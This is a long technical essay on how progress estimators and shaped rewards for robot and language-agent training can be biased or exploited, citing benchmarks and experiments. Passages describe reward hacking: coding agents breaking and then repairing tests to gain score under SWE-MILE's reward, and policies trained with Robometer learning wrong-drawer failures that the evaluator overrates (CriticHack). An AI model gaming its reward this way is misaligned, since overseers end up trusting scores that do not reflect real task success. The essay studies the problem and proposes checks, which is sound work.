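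Even when the policy that maximizes the reward is the intended one, training may not find it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other rewarded only answers that satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could teach the model to satisfy only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. A likely reason is that training with partial credit reinforces answers that satisfy only the easy constraint until the model rarely tries anything else. In other cases, the all-or-nothing reward failed and the model quickly learned both constraints from partial credit.

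### Unequal steps and skipped steps

If all subtasks have equal weight, tapping a search box counts as much as choosing the right article. A person can instead assign weights based on how long each subtask takes, how difficult it is or how much it matters to the user. SARM bases them on time, so folding the shirt gets 55% of the credit and putting it in the corner gets 10%. If the aim is to raise the chance of success, the most valuable subtasks are the ones where attempts usually fail, and neither equal nor time-based weights identify them.

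A fixed list can also penalise an agent for finding a better route. In the bread example, an agent might reach the article through a link on the home page without searching. If progress counts matching actions, this run cannot score more than 2/4. *ProgRM* avoids the problem by labelling each action by its position in the list, so opening the article scores 0.75 and tapping the bookmark button scores 1. The same rule can give a score of 1 for bookmarking the wrong article.

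*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* gives full credit for earlier points once the agent reaches a later one that makes them unnecessary. If a reference proof establishes two lemmas before its main result, a proof that reaches the result directly gets credit for both lemmas. This works if the later point does make the earlier ones unnecessary. A robot that puts a lid on an empty box has reached a later step, but it still needs to fill the box.

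Other systems deliberately require every subtask. In the *ViStep-RL* test of 200 episodes, the 7-billion-parameter agent gave 135 correct answers but completed every subtask only 120 times. The other 15 answers were correct but lacked the full chain of evidence. Withholding credit for them is reasonable if users need to check where an answer came from, but a mistake if they only need the answer.

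### Applying the four tests

A reward based only on the change in the subtask fraction doesn't always pass the first test, because the policy that maximises it may not maximise the chance of success. In the plug example, the reward fails with ten subtasks but passes with four. The reward always passes if some policy can complete the task every time and only a true success scores 1. Otherwise, designers need to add a large enough extra reward for success, or use exact shaping on top of a true success reward.

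Designers can choose whether an agent loses credit for undoing its work. ProgressCompass never reopens a finished step. If a robot puts a cup on a shelf and then knocks it off while adding a plate, such a system can count both steps as complete even though the cup is on the floor. Withdrawing credit would be wrong for the red blocks, though, because the robot has to take each one off the green mat again. A list therefore needs to specify whether each subtask is an event that only has to happen once or a condition that must still hold at the end. In *ProgRM*, the labels never decrease during a run, although in one example the trained model's score dropped when the agent went back a page, then rose again.

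Agents can sometimes exploit a reward even if it subtracts credit for lost progress. *SWE-MILE* (2026) trains coding agents on changes in a score that includes finding relevant files and repairing failed tests. Breaking working code lowers the score, and repairing it raises the score again. But the method also limits how much a large change in test results can affect the reward in a single step. An agent that breaks many tests at once and repairs them one at a time could gain more reward than it lost, because the limit could reduce the loss.

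Counting completed subtasks doesn't favor faster routes, but discounting the reward does. Suppose the agent reaches a milestone at each of the 4 steps after the shared one on the fast route, and at steps 1, 4, 7 and 10 on the safe route. With the difference reward, the fast route is better when γ is below about 0.98, compared with 0.95 for a plain success reward. The threshold is higher because partial credit arrives sooner on the fast route and little of it depends on success. *ProgRM* trained its agents with γ = 0.9.

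*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) tries to encourage speed by discounting rewards. Each action that leads up to a completed milestone earns the milestone's reward multiplied by γ for each step between the action and the milestone. But these rewards add up to more when the agent takes longer. With γ = 0.9, two steps earn a total of 1.9 times the milestone reward, and ten steps earn about 6.5 times. Any preference for speed must therefore come from how training compares the actions with one another.

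An unfamiliar method gets the same score as a familiar one only if the subtasks describe results rather than actions. A robot that slides a box onto a shelf gets full credit for "the box is on the shelf" but none for "lift the box". If the system also requires the robot to lift the box first, it won't count the box as being on the shelf, so it won't count the task as complete.

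## Progress as resemblance to demonstrations

A list of required results can give full credit to a method that nobody has demonstrated. Some estimators instead measure how closely an attempt resembles a successful one by comparing the scene with a picture of the finished task or with recordings of successes. Any definition of progress learned from demonstrations can be biased, because the estimator has to guess about scenes that the recordings don't contain.

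### Distance to a picture of the goal

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image. Similar images should have embeddings that lie close together, so an engineer can photograph the finished task and score any scene by

p = −‖φ(scene) − φ(goal image)‖,

where φ is the network and the bars stand for straight-line distance. The score rises towards 0 as the scene approaches the picture.

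Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained a network called VIP for this purpose on videos of people doing everyday tasks. Training treats the last frame of a clip as the goal and gives a reward of −1 for every earlier frame. A frame k steps before the end then has the value

−(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(k−1)) = −(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ),

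which is a discounted count of the steps to go. VIP has no separate output for this value. Training adjusts the embeddings until the distance between them plays that role. It pulls the first and last frames of a clip together, and it penalises departures from the rule that the distance now should be 1 plus γ times the distance one frame later.

The target is a form of steps-to-go, but the output is a distance, which is the same in both directions. Many tasks are much easier to undo than to redo. A cup can fall off a shelf in a few frames, while putting it back takes hundreds. If clips of falling cups lead the model to place the two scenes close together, it will also score a cup on the floor as nearly back on the shelf.

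VIP's reward is the change in the score from one step to the next. Ma and colleagues describe it as a raw distance reward plus shaping that preserves the best policy. But that policy is best only for staying close to the goal image, because the formula contains no reward for completing the task.

In a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks, a search program tried sequences of actions and kept those that VIP scored highest. It solved about 30% of the tasks with the standard amount of search and 44% with more. Other embeddings often did worse with more search, which suggests the program was finding scenes that scored well without advancing the task. On a real robot arm, Ma and colleagues used VIP to decide which parts of about 20 demonstrations a policy should copy most closely. It then folded a towel in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 when it copied every part equally.

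### Similarity to successful recordings

*LIV* (2023) extended VIP's approach to a shared embedding for images and text, so that a sentence could replace the picture. Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, also compare video with text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. On successful recordings, they train the embeddings so that the similarity between the video so far and the instruction equals t/T. They score a failed attempt by its highest similarity to any success in a reference set.

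A scene may still look partly complete after the robot has failed, so Liufu and colleagues multiply that similarity by (1 − t/T)³. An attempt whose similarity stays at 0.8 gets a label of 0.8 at the start, 0.1 halfway through and 0.006 after four fifths of its length. The label falls with time whatever the robot does. Successful recordings and recoveries from mistakes get a label of 1 throughout, and the actions that lead into a mistake get 0.

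The labels aren't a reward. The policy receives them as an extra input while it learns to copy the recorded actions, and on the robot this input is always 1. The table shows success at folding a towel, with 10 attempts in each condition. All three policies learned from the same mixture of successes, failures and recoveries:

| Progress labels | Undisturbed | After a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
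| SARM | 50% | 20% |
| RePO-VLA | 70% | 70% |

SARM, the stage-based model from the shirt-folding experiments, sometimes gave rising scores after a physical failure and unstable scores while the robot regrasped. RePO-VLA's labels needed plenty of recovery data. With a quarter of that data, the full method succeeded in 30% of disturbed attempts across four tasks, compared with 37.5% for its first training stage, which doesn't use the labels. Liufu and colleagues varied the strength of the decay but didn't replace the similarity score with a constant, so the decay may account for much of the benefit.

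*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses similarity only to find the robot's place in one successful recording. The model compares the last five frames with every five-frame clip of the recording and takes the position of the best match as the progress estimate. If the match is too weak, the estimate does not change. The robot receives a reward of 1 each time the estimate reaches a new high, along with the task's own success signal. Across nine simulated tasks, this worked better than using the similarity itself as the reward.

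Yang and colleagues also compared several models on one successful and one failed attempt to fold cloth, counting how often each model's estimate reached a new high. The failed attempt scored 82% as high as the successful one under VIP and 50% as high under RARM. Without the rule about weak matches, the failed attempt scored almost twice as high as the successful one. This is only one pair of attempts, but it suggests that doubtful matches can add up quickly.

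RARM also gives more reward for following the recording closely. A robot that passes through clips 21 to 60 one at a time can earn 40, while one that takes a shortcut from clip 20 to clip 60 earns 1.

### Steps back and near-misses

*Grana* (2026) describes a robot that loses the screw it is inserting, picks up a drill and brings it to the empty hole. The robot then puts the drill back, grasps the screw again and inserts it. *Grana*'s training labels depend on subtasks, so progress stays at 6/9 for 19 seconds while the robot handles the drill, and rises only as it recovers the screw.

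A resemblance score could easily get both parts of this episode wrong. A drill at the hole looks like a later stage of the task, so the score may rise. Taking the drill away is necessary, but it makes the scene look less advanced, so the score may fall.

With an undiscounted difference reward, a robot that withdraws to get a better grip regains the lost credit when it finishes the task. Withdrawing causes more trouble when training scores each stretch of actions separately, as in VIP's towel experiment, where it would count for less than standing still. Steps-to-go labels avoid this problem if a successful recording includes the withdrawal, because every step of it brings the end closer.

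Similarity scores can also differ between equally good outcomes. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to changes of viewpoint and to tasks with several valid solutions. Suppose the task is only to put a cup on the shelf, and the cup's handle points left in the goal picture. A cup on the shelf with its handle pointing right may score lower.

Near-misses, by contrast, can score too high. A plug resting against a socket looks almost the same as one that is fully in. If such failures score 0.9 and successes score 1, a 25-percentage-point difference in success rate changes the average total of an undiscounted difference reward by only 0.025. Partial credit for subtasks has the same effect.

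### Scenes the demonstrators never reached

An estimator can have a bias towards the demonstrators without comparing anything with a recording. Training typically minimises an average error such as

Σ (share of recorded frames showing scene h) × (estimate for h − label for h)².

If no recording contains a scene, any estimate for it fits the data equally well. The network still outputs a number, which depends on how it extends patterns from the recorded scenes. This applies whether the network estimates elapsed fractions, steps-to-go, discounted values or success probabilities. Recipes built from the steps that successful runs share have a similar bias, because they can include the demonstrators' habits as requirements.

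When every demonstrator lifted the box, the estimator's guess about sliding it can determine which method earns more reward. Suppose progress is 0.5 before the robot moves the box and 1 when the box is in place, and reward is the change in estimated progress. Lifting and sliding each take 10 steps and always work. The estimator raises progress by 0.05 per step during a lift, but it outputs 0.2 during a slide until the box arrives. Without discounting, both methods earn 0.5. With γ = 0.9, lifting earns about 0.33 and sliding about 0.01. If the estimator had happened to output 0.9 during the slide, sliding would have earned about 0.44, more than lifting, even though both methods work equally well.

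These errors don't average out during training. The agent returns to scenes that the estimator overrates, so someone may notice the problem. If the estimator underrates a good method, the agent tries it a few times and drops it, and nobody learns that it would have worked.

Extrapolation can also help, as it did for the simulated point that dropped its demonstrators' detours.

### Progress learned from NetHack players

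A bias towards the demonstrators can be useful when an agent would otherwise have little to guide its exploration. *Learning About Progress from Experts* (Bruce, Anand and colleagues, 2023) tested this in NetHack, a dungeon game with 121 possible actions and a new layout in every game. The study used 16,478 sessions, or about 184 million steps, from ten of the top-ranked players on a public server. The recordings contained the screens but not the players' actions.

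Their model takes two screens from the same session, at steps i and j, and predicts the signed logarithm of the time between them:

sgn(j − i) × log(1 + |j − i|).

The sign is negative if the second screen came before the first. The logarithm keeps very long gaps, of up to 10,000 steps, from dominating training. While the agent plays, the system converts the prediction back into steps. It multiplies the predicted time between the screen eight steps ago and the current one by 0.01 and adds the result to the task's reward as a bonus. At the experts' usual pace, the bonus is about 0.08 per step. If the agent achieves in eight steps what usually took the experts 40, the bonus is 0.4.

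Bruce and colleagues tested seven tasks, with five runs per task and a billion training steps per run. Five of the tasks gave a reward of 1,000 for reaching a goal, such as a certain depth in the dungeon, and no reward before that. On four tasks, only their agent earned any reward. The competing methods included copying the experts and rewarding the agent for finding unfamiliar scenes. The strongest competitor rewarded changes on the screen that were likely in expert play, and their agent beat it in about 70% of comparisons between randomly chosen runs.

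Only about 55% of predictions were within 50% of the true time, but this was accurate enough to guide exploration. The researchers had to hide the game's clock because a model that could read it relied on it almost entirely, and agents trained with that model explored poorly.

This reward isn't exact shaping, so it could change which policy is best, but its small weight makes that unlikely here. With the discount factor of 0.997 that Bruce and colleagues used, collecting 0.08 per step forever is worth about 27. Reaching the goal is worth more than that even from 1,200 steps away, and episodes on the hardest task averaged about 550 steps.

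The agents gained predicted progress faster than the experts but also played more recklessly. Time between screens measures how far the experts got but leaves out much of their caution.

In a simpler test on an open grid, the demonstrator deliberately chose the best move only 2.5% of the time and otherwise moved at random. The agent still learned much more direct paths than the demonstrator's. The model's only input was the displacement between two squares, so a direction learned in one part of the grid applied everywhere, including squares the demonstrator had never visited. A wall across the grid would have made that extrapolation misleading.

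### Should the learner stay close?

Bruce and colleagues argue that following the experts' general direction keeps exploration near sensible paths, where the agent can learn something useful even from random deviations. Staying near these paths also keeps the agent in scenes where the estimator has data. Otherwise, the agent may learn mainly from the estimator's mistakes.

An agent rewarded for resembling demonstrations may never find a better method. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), which trains agents to play Minecraft, points out that the best demonstrations limit what pure imitation can achieve. A progress reward is less restrictive because it doesn't require the agent to copy individual actions, which is why the grid agent did better than its demonstrator. But it still makes speeding up a known method easier than discovering a new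 one, since a new method has to pass through scenes that aren't in the demonstrations, where the reward is a guess.

The bias therefore helps most early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds, and does the most harm once the agent performs as well as its demonstrators. Designers can reduce the weight of the progress reward as training continues, retrain the estimator on the agent's own attempts, or use the demonstration without changing which policy is best.

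### One imperfect demonstration as a potential

*D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) shapes rewards with a single demonstration, which can be a poor one. At each step, it measures the distance between the agent's position and the demonstrator's next position in the recording, and uses the negative of that distance as the potential. Because potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, this holds even if the demonstrator went to the wrong place.

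The agent also receives the demonstrator's next position as a goal. After each episode, the method relabels the agent's moves as attempts to reach places it did reach, which gives the agent extra practice at following goals.

Wang and colleagues tested D-Shape on empty grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30 squares. The agent received −1 per step until it reached the opposite corner or the 500-step limit. Each condition had 30 training runs. Given a demonstration of a shortest route, D-Shape learned faster than Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and faster than three methods that also used the demonstration. When the demonstrations ended between 2 and 12 squares from the goal, D-Shape still reached the best possible return in every case.

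The demonstration still influenced which route the agent took. On the 20-by-20 grid, more than 35 billion routes are equally short. The demonstrator had followed the bottom and right edges, and the agent's visits clustered there too. Exact shaping keeps all the best routes tied, but the agent tends to settle on the one the shaping steered it towards.

Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting the distance to the demonstrator directly from the reward, without shaping. When they gave this penalty a weight of 25, the agent's return moved away from the best possible one. To see how a large weight can do this, suppose the demonstrator stops 6 squares from the goal with 468 steps left. If the agent stays there too, its total is −468. If it walks to the goal, it loses 6 for the steps and 21 times the weight for its distance from the demonstrator along the way (1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21). With a weight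 of 20, walking gives a total of −426, which is better than staying, but with a weight of 25 it gives −531, so the best policy is to stay short of the goal.

These grids suit D-Shape because they have no obstacles, so the distance between two squares equals the number of moves between them. A robot that relies on cameras would need a learned distance such as VIP's, which would have the same errors with fallen cups and near-misses.

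## What tests of progress estimators show

Researchers usually judge a progress estimator either by measuring its value-order correlation (VOC) on successful recordings or by training a policy with its scores and counting how often the policy succeeds. An estimator can do well on both tests even if its scores don't track the task state.

### What the usual tests miss

VOC compares the scores with the order of the frames, so any score that rises steadily with time does well. It can even favour an estimator that counts frames over one that assesses what the frames show. Suppose a robot carries a cup halfway to a shelf, drops it, starts again and succeeds, and the correct scores for 12 frames are 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 15, 25, 35, 45, 60, 80 and 100. An estimator that outputs these scores has a VOC of 0.79, while one that counts frames has a VOC of 1.

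A failed attempt can also have a high VOC if its scores rise early and then level off. This can happen because VOC measures order and not completion, as Chen and colleagues point out. Their TOPReward method scores a video by the probability that the task is complete.

A trained policy's success depends not only on the reward but also on exploration, the policy's architecture, how the scene is reset and the dynamics of the environment, according to a survey by Zhang and colleagues. A better policy therefore doesn't prove that the progress scores were accurate. Accurate scores may also fail to improve the policy, for example if the estimator is too slow to run during training.

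### Labels that can fall

Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K (November 2026) to separate the task state from elapsed time. Its 1,117 videos show five kinds of robot carrying out 52 tasks under learned policies, so the failures, retries and half-finished attempts occurred naturally. The benchmark counts each camera view of an attempt, and each version with a narrower instruction, as a separate video, so there are far fewer independent attempts than videos.

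For each task, the researchers listed the conditions the instruction requires. Annotators went through the attempts frame by frame, marking completions, failed tries and losses. A program turned these events into a score over time, which falls when the robot loses something it had achieved. The score falls at least once in more than half of the attempts.

In one attempt at putting books back on a shelf, a robot sweeps the shelf and a shelved book off the table after 19.6 seconds, and the progress label drops to 0. A label that counted completed actions would have stayed at 0.25. Liang and colleagues plotted scores from nine evaluators for this attempt. Five evaluators' scores dropped to 0.05 or below, and two evaluators' scores ended higher than before the accident.

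The full study covers 27 evaluators, of which 19 are specialised robot models, seven are general-purpose vision-language models, and one chooses between fixed answers. The main test checks whether the evaluator's score moved in the same direction as the label in each one-second interval where the label changed. Only 1,702 of the 17,381 changes were falls, so an evaluator that always predicted a rise would be right 90% of the time.

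Liang and colleagues therefore report falls separately, using the F1 score. Precision is the share of predicted falls that were real, and recall is the share of real falls that the evaluator predicted. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Robometer had a precision of 0.181 and a recall of 0.263, which gives an F1 of 0.214.

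### The clock wins on VOC

Liang and colleagues included a clock as a control, which ignores the video and outputs the fraction of time elapsed. The table compares the clock with six of the evaluators. One is VLAC-Cut, a robot model whose training data contain labeled setbacks. Another is GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model that received the whole video and gave a completion percentage for each frame. The ranking column gives Kendall's τ between the final scores and how complete each attempt was.

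| Evaluator | Output | VOC | Ranking of attempts (τ) | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Elapsed fraction | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | Grade from 1 to 5 | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| Robometer-4B | Progress from 0 to 1 | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| TOPReward | Log-probability of completion | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.182 |
| RynnValue-8B | Seconds left | 0.522 | 0.390 | 0.236 |
| VLAC-Cut | Progress percentage | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
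| GPT-6.1 Sol | Completion percentage | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

The clock had a higher VOC than all 27 evaluators but detected no falls. Among the specialised models, VOC was only weakly related to how well a model detected falls. RoboReward had one of the highest VOCs in that group but the lowest F1. Its five grades are too coarse to register most changes, and its score stayed the same in 73% of the intervals. This is partly because the test doesn't match RoboReward's purpose, which is to grade whole episodes.

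Most of the other specialised models have the opposite problem. Their scores fluctuate, and the typical model predicts a fall in a quarter of the intervals in which the task state rises. With an undiscounted difference reward, these false falls cancel out over an episode, but they still add noise to the credit for individual actions. GPT-6.1 Sol predicts far fewer false falls. About 74% of the falls it predicted were real, but it detected only 24% of all falls.

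A miss on this test doesn't always reflect a fault in the evaluator, because of how the labels work. The labels give provisional credit during a try and withdraw it if the try fails, which accounts for about half of the falls. An evaluator that never credited the try has no credit to withdraw, so its score stays the same and the test counts a miss.

Liang and colleagues also compared each evaluator's scores with elapsed time and with the task state over whole attempts. They used the 131 attempts in which the task state fell at some point or the task was never completed. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the scores correlated more closely with elapsed time than with the task state in most of these attempts. Robometer's scores did so in 75% of attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol's in 39%. The difference between the two correlations was usually small, with a median of at most 0.05 for every evaluator.

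### Two results for TOPReward

TOPReward's VOC of 0.379 is far below the average of 0.945 that Chen and colleagues report on their own benchmark. Both figures come from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, so the choice of model doesn't explain the gap.

Chen and colleagues used 497 recordings covering 113 tasks. Liang and colleagues used different recordings and also measured VOC only on successes, but a learned policy can hesitate and retry before it succeeds, and an estimator that registers the retries gets a lower VOC. Liang and colleagues' videos show one camera view at a time, and about a third of the views don't fully show whether the task is complete.

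The formulas differ too. Chen and colleagues use rank correlation, which measures whether the scores are in the right order, while Liang and colleagues use Pearson correlation, which also depends on how closely the scores follow a straight line. Suppose the log-probabilities for five frames are −10, −9.9, −9.8, −9.7 and −1. They are in the right order, so the rank correlation is 1, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.73. TOPReward's scores could easily follow this pattern, because a log-probability can jump when the task is finished.

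Finally, Liang and colleagues ran TOPReward through code from the Robometer project, and a score based on the probability of a single word may be sensitive to small changes in prompt formatting. No experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

TOPReward probably ranked attempts poorly for another reason. Liang and colleagues rescaled its scores to a fixed range. If they did this separately for each video, failed attempts could score as high as successful ones, as in Chen and colleagues' progress curves.

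### Four ways to look successful

RRM-Bench-1K groups its hardest cases into four contrasts, each of which separates the task state from something that usually accompanies it.

A robot may move as if doing a task but have no effect, such as when it wipes a table with an empty gripper or presses a switch that doesn't flip. In one attempt, a robot made the motion of watering a plant without watering it. Scores from six of the nine evaluators plotted for this attempt stayed the same or rose afterwards.

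A robot may grasp, carry and release an object correctly but put it in the wrong place. In one attempt, a robot released a product into the wrong basket. Claude Opus 5.5's score for the attempt rose to full progress, and of the nine evaluators plotted, only VLAC-Cut gave a final score near zero.

To measure how often such failures earn full credit, Liang and colleagues counted how many of 34 failed attempts from these two groups had a final score at least as high as the median completed attempt at the same task. The share was 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 9% for Robometer, 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B, an earlier model that judges changes between frames. VLAC-Cut credits failures this often even though it has the best F1 for detecting falls among the specialised models that see one camera view.

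Wrong placements were also hard to detect as they happened. When an object was dropped or a release failed, the general-purpose models predicted a fall in progress much more often than they did overall. When an object was put in the wrong place, they did so only slightly more often than overall, and no specialised model caught more than half of these errors. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like progress to any model that doesn't check the destination against the instruction.

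In **lost achievement**, the robot completes part of the task and then undoes it, as when it knocked over the bookshelf. Robometer detected 55% of these losses, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none. The benchmark has only 66 of them, from seven attempts, so these percentages are rough.

The hidden-view test uses two recordings of the same attempt, one from a camera that shows the decisive moment and one from a camera that doesn't. Hiding the moment made 24 of 26 evaluators less accurate. In 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models predicted a rise in progress in 55% to 99% of the intervals when they compared two frames at a time. The prompt required them to choose between a rise and a fall, with no option for uncertainty. When the same models scored the whole video, their scores hardly changed, which is sensible but counts as an error in this test.

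More cameras can help. On 205 clips filmed by three cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for falls rose from 0.348 with the main view to 0.514 with all three.

### Whole attempts are easier to rank

The same evaluators were much better at judging how an attempt ended. Liang and colleagues tested this on 28 tasks whose attempts ended at different levels of completion. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the most complete attempt the highest final score in 85% of the tasks, whereas choosing an attempt at random would pick the most complete one in 44%.

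Final scores also worked well for filtering data. About 47% of all attempts were fully complete. Among the 10% of attempts that each model gave the highest final scores, 100% were fully complete for Robometer and 93% for RoboReward, even though RoboReward had been the worst specialised model at detecting falls. VLAC-8B did no better than chance, at 40%.

An engineer could therefore use Robometer or RoboReward to choose recordings for a policy to copy, even though neither tracks setbacks reliably. A difference reward requires reliable tracking of setbacks because it is calculated from each change in the score. A reward given only at the end of the episode doesn't, but a policy trained on it can still learn to fail in ways that the evaluator overrates.

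### Attempts that people would reject

The labels in RRM-Bench-1K record which conditions hold, but people also care about how the robot achieves them. *Position*, by Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, compares reward models with human judgements from RoboArena, a project where people run several unidentified policies on the same task and score each attempt from 0 to 100.

The researchers tested *ReWiND*, Generative Value Learning with GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine, which learned to predict the change in progress between two moments. For each pair of attempts that people had scored differently, they checked whether the model scored the same attempt higher. Guessing would match people 50% of the time. The models agreed with people 72% to 77% of the time on picking up and placing objects, 60% to about 65% on reorienting objects and pouring, and 52% to 62% on using tools.

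In one of the researchers' own recordings, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and put it on a table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave the attempt high scores. In a recording from RoboArena, a robot spilled nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and two of the three models kept raising their scores. Those rising scores would count in the models' favor on a VOC test.

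The researchers scored each attempt by adding up the model's rewards at every step, which may explain some of the disagreement. If a model outputs progress numbers, this sum treats them as state-score rewards, so a slow attempt can score higher than a fast one that went equally well.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy blame a shortage of recorded failures, since robot datasets consist mostly of successes. To test this, they added failure examples to the prompt for Generative Value Learning. Written descriptions of failures made little difference, but videos of real failures improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, the model also needed examples of how the score should change during a failure, which improved agreement by about 10%. To make these examples, they had the model score pairs of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that matched the human preference.

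The failures came from the same tasks as the test, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would recognise new kinds of failure. The experiment also changed only the prompt, and nobody trained a policy with the improved scores.

### Training a policy against the score

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a policy learns from an evaluator that overrates some failures. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer further open and failed to open the middle one.

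The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made a wrong-drawer failure in 14.1%. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts. In most versions, the reward came at the end of the attempt. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over three to five runs and measured on 512 test attempts per run:

| Reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |
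| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward's grade | +5.9 | +11.6 |

Judged by success rate alone, all three rewards would have seemed to work. The effect carried over to a real robot arm, which ran the simulation-trained policies for 120 attempts per reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer and to 10.0% with true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion.

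Testing Robometer on recordings would not have revealed the problem either. Robometer scored successes above failures in 85% of comparisons between the two from the starting policy, but in only 54% of comparisons where the failure was a wrong-drawer failure, which is barely better than guessing. Wrong-drawer failures made up only about a sixth of all failures, so they hardly affected the overall figure.

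Robometer distinguished between kinds of task but not between the drawers named in the instruction. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", Robometer's average scores fell to about 0.01. When they changed the instruction to name the top drawer, Robometer still scored attempts that opened the middle drawer higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.60.

The researchers explain the result with a standard model of training, in which the policy maximises reward but is penalised for moving away from its starting behaviour. The best policy under that penalty gives each attempt a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts.

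Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Most attempts failed without opening either drawer far enough and scored low, so training turned some of them into successes and others into wrong-drawer failures. Wrong-drawer failures became more common even though they scored slightly lower on average than successes.

Stronger optimisation can reduce success. In a second set-up, the policy stayed fixed and training only changed which of 24 random inputs it received. In one run of 64 attempts, wrong-drawer failures rose by 46 and successes fell by 8.

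Luo and colleagues then made predictions for a new task before training. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so each decoy stack took the place of a correct one. The researchers predicted that decoy stacks would increase only where they scored higher on average than correct stacks. Decoy stacks scored higher in one of three arrangements, and training with Robometer there raised them from 20% to 69%. In the other two, decoy stacks disappeared and success reached 88% and 84%.

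Engineers can use the same comparison as a check before training. They run the starting policy a few hundred times, label the outcomes, and compare the evaluator's average score for each kind of failure with its average for the attempts that the failure could replace. The check gave the right answer in all nine of the researchers' studies, and they had predicted seven of the results in advance. It catches only the kinds of failure that someone thought to label.

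They also found a repair, which was to put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place after each simulated attempt, render the images again and give those to Robometer. Success on the drawer task then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, almost the same as with true completion. The repair requires a simulator and could hide other damage. If a robot knocked over a bowl that the instruction didn't mention, the new images would show the bowl upright.

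### Changing only the definition

An experiment that isolates the definition of progress has to keep the model, the data and the learning algorithm fixed. *CriticHack* comes close by testing a second way of using Robometer. The robot's reward at every step was Robometer's progress estimate minus a fixed penalty, and the episode ended when the estimated success probability passed 0.6. The starting policy and the training algorithm were the same as before.

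Wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.1 points and successes by 5.7 points. When the reward was the success probability at the end, the increases were 10.9 and 10.2 points, respectively. The comparison also changed the timing of the reward, added a cost for each step and allowed episodes to end early, so the smaller gain in success may be unrelated to the definition. The similar rise in wrong-drawer failures is easier to explain, because a model that can't identify the drawer named in the instruction will overrate the wrong one under either definition. In a related experiment, the model's success test classified 89% of wrong-drawer failures as successes, but only 73% of actual successes.

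Several experiments from earlier sections changed fewer things at once. Lee and colleagues compared learned progress scores with a learned success-or-failure score, and Liu and colleagues asked the same judge model two questions. Wang and colleagues measured PRIME's remaining path by distance and by steps, and *ProgRM* compared recipe labels with the app's own milestones.

All of these comparisons except the one in *ProgRM* found large differences, and the weaker score was either harder to learn or gave useful and useless actions values that were too similar. These practical properties can matter as much as whether the definition is sound in theory. None of the experiments compares all five definitions.

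Liang and colleagues made a related comparison without training a policy. They gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the same videos and asked for progress in two ways. When given two frames and asked which was closer to completion, the model detected 38% of falls, and 29% of the falls it predicted were real. When given the whole video and asked for a completion percentage for each frame, it detected 20% of falls, but 69% of those it predicted were real. The amount of video also differed between the two methods, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the definition of progress alone.
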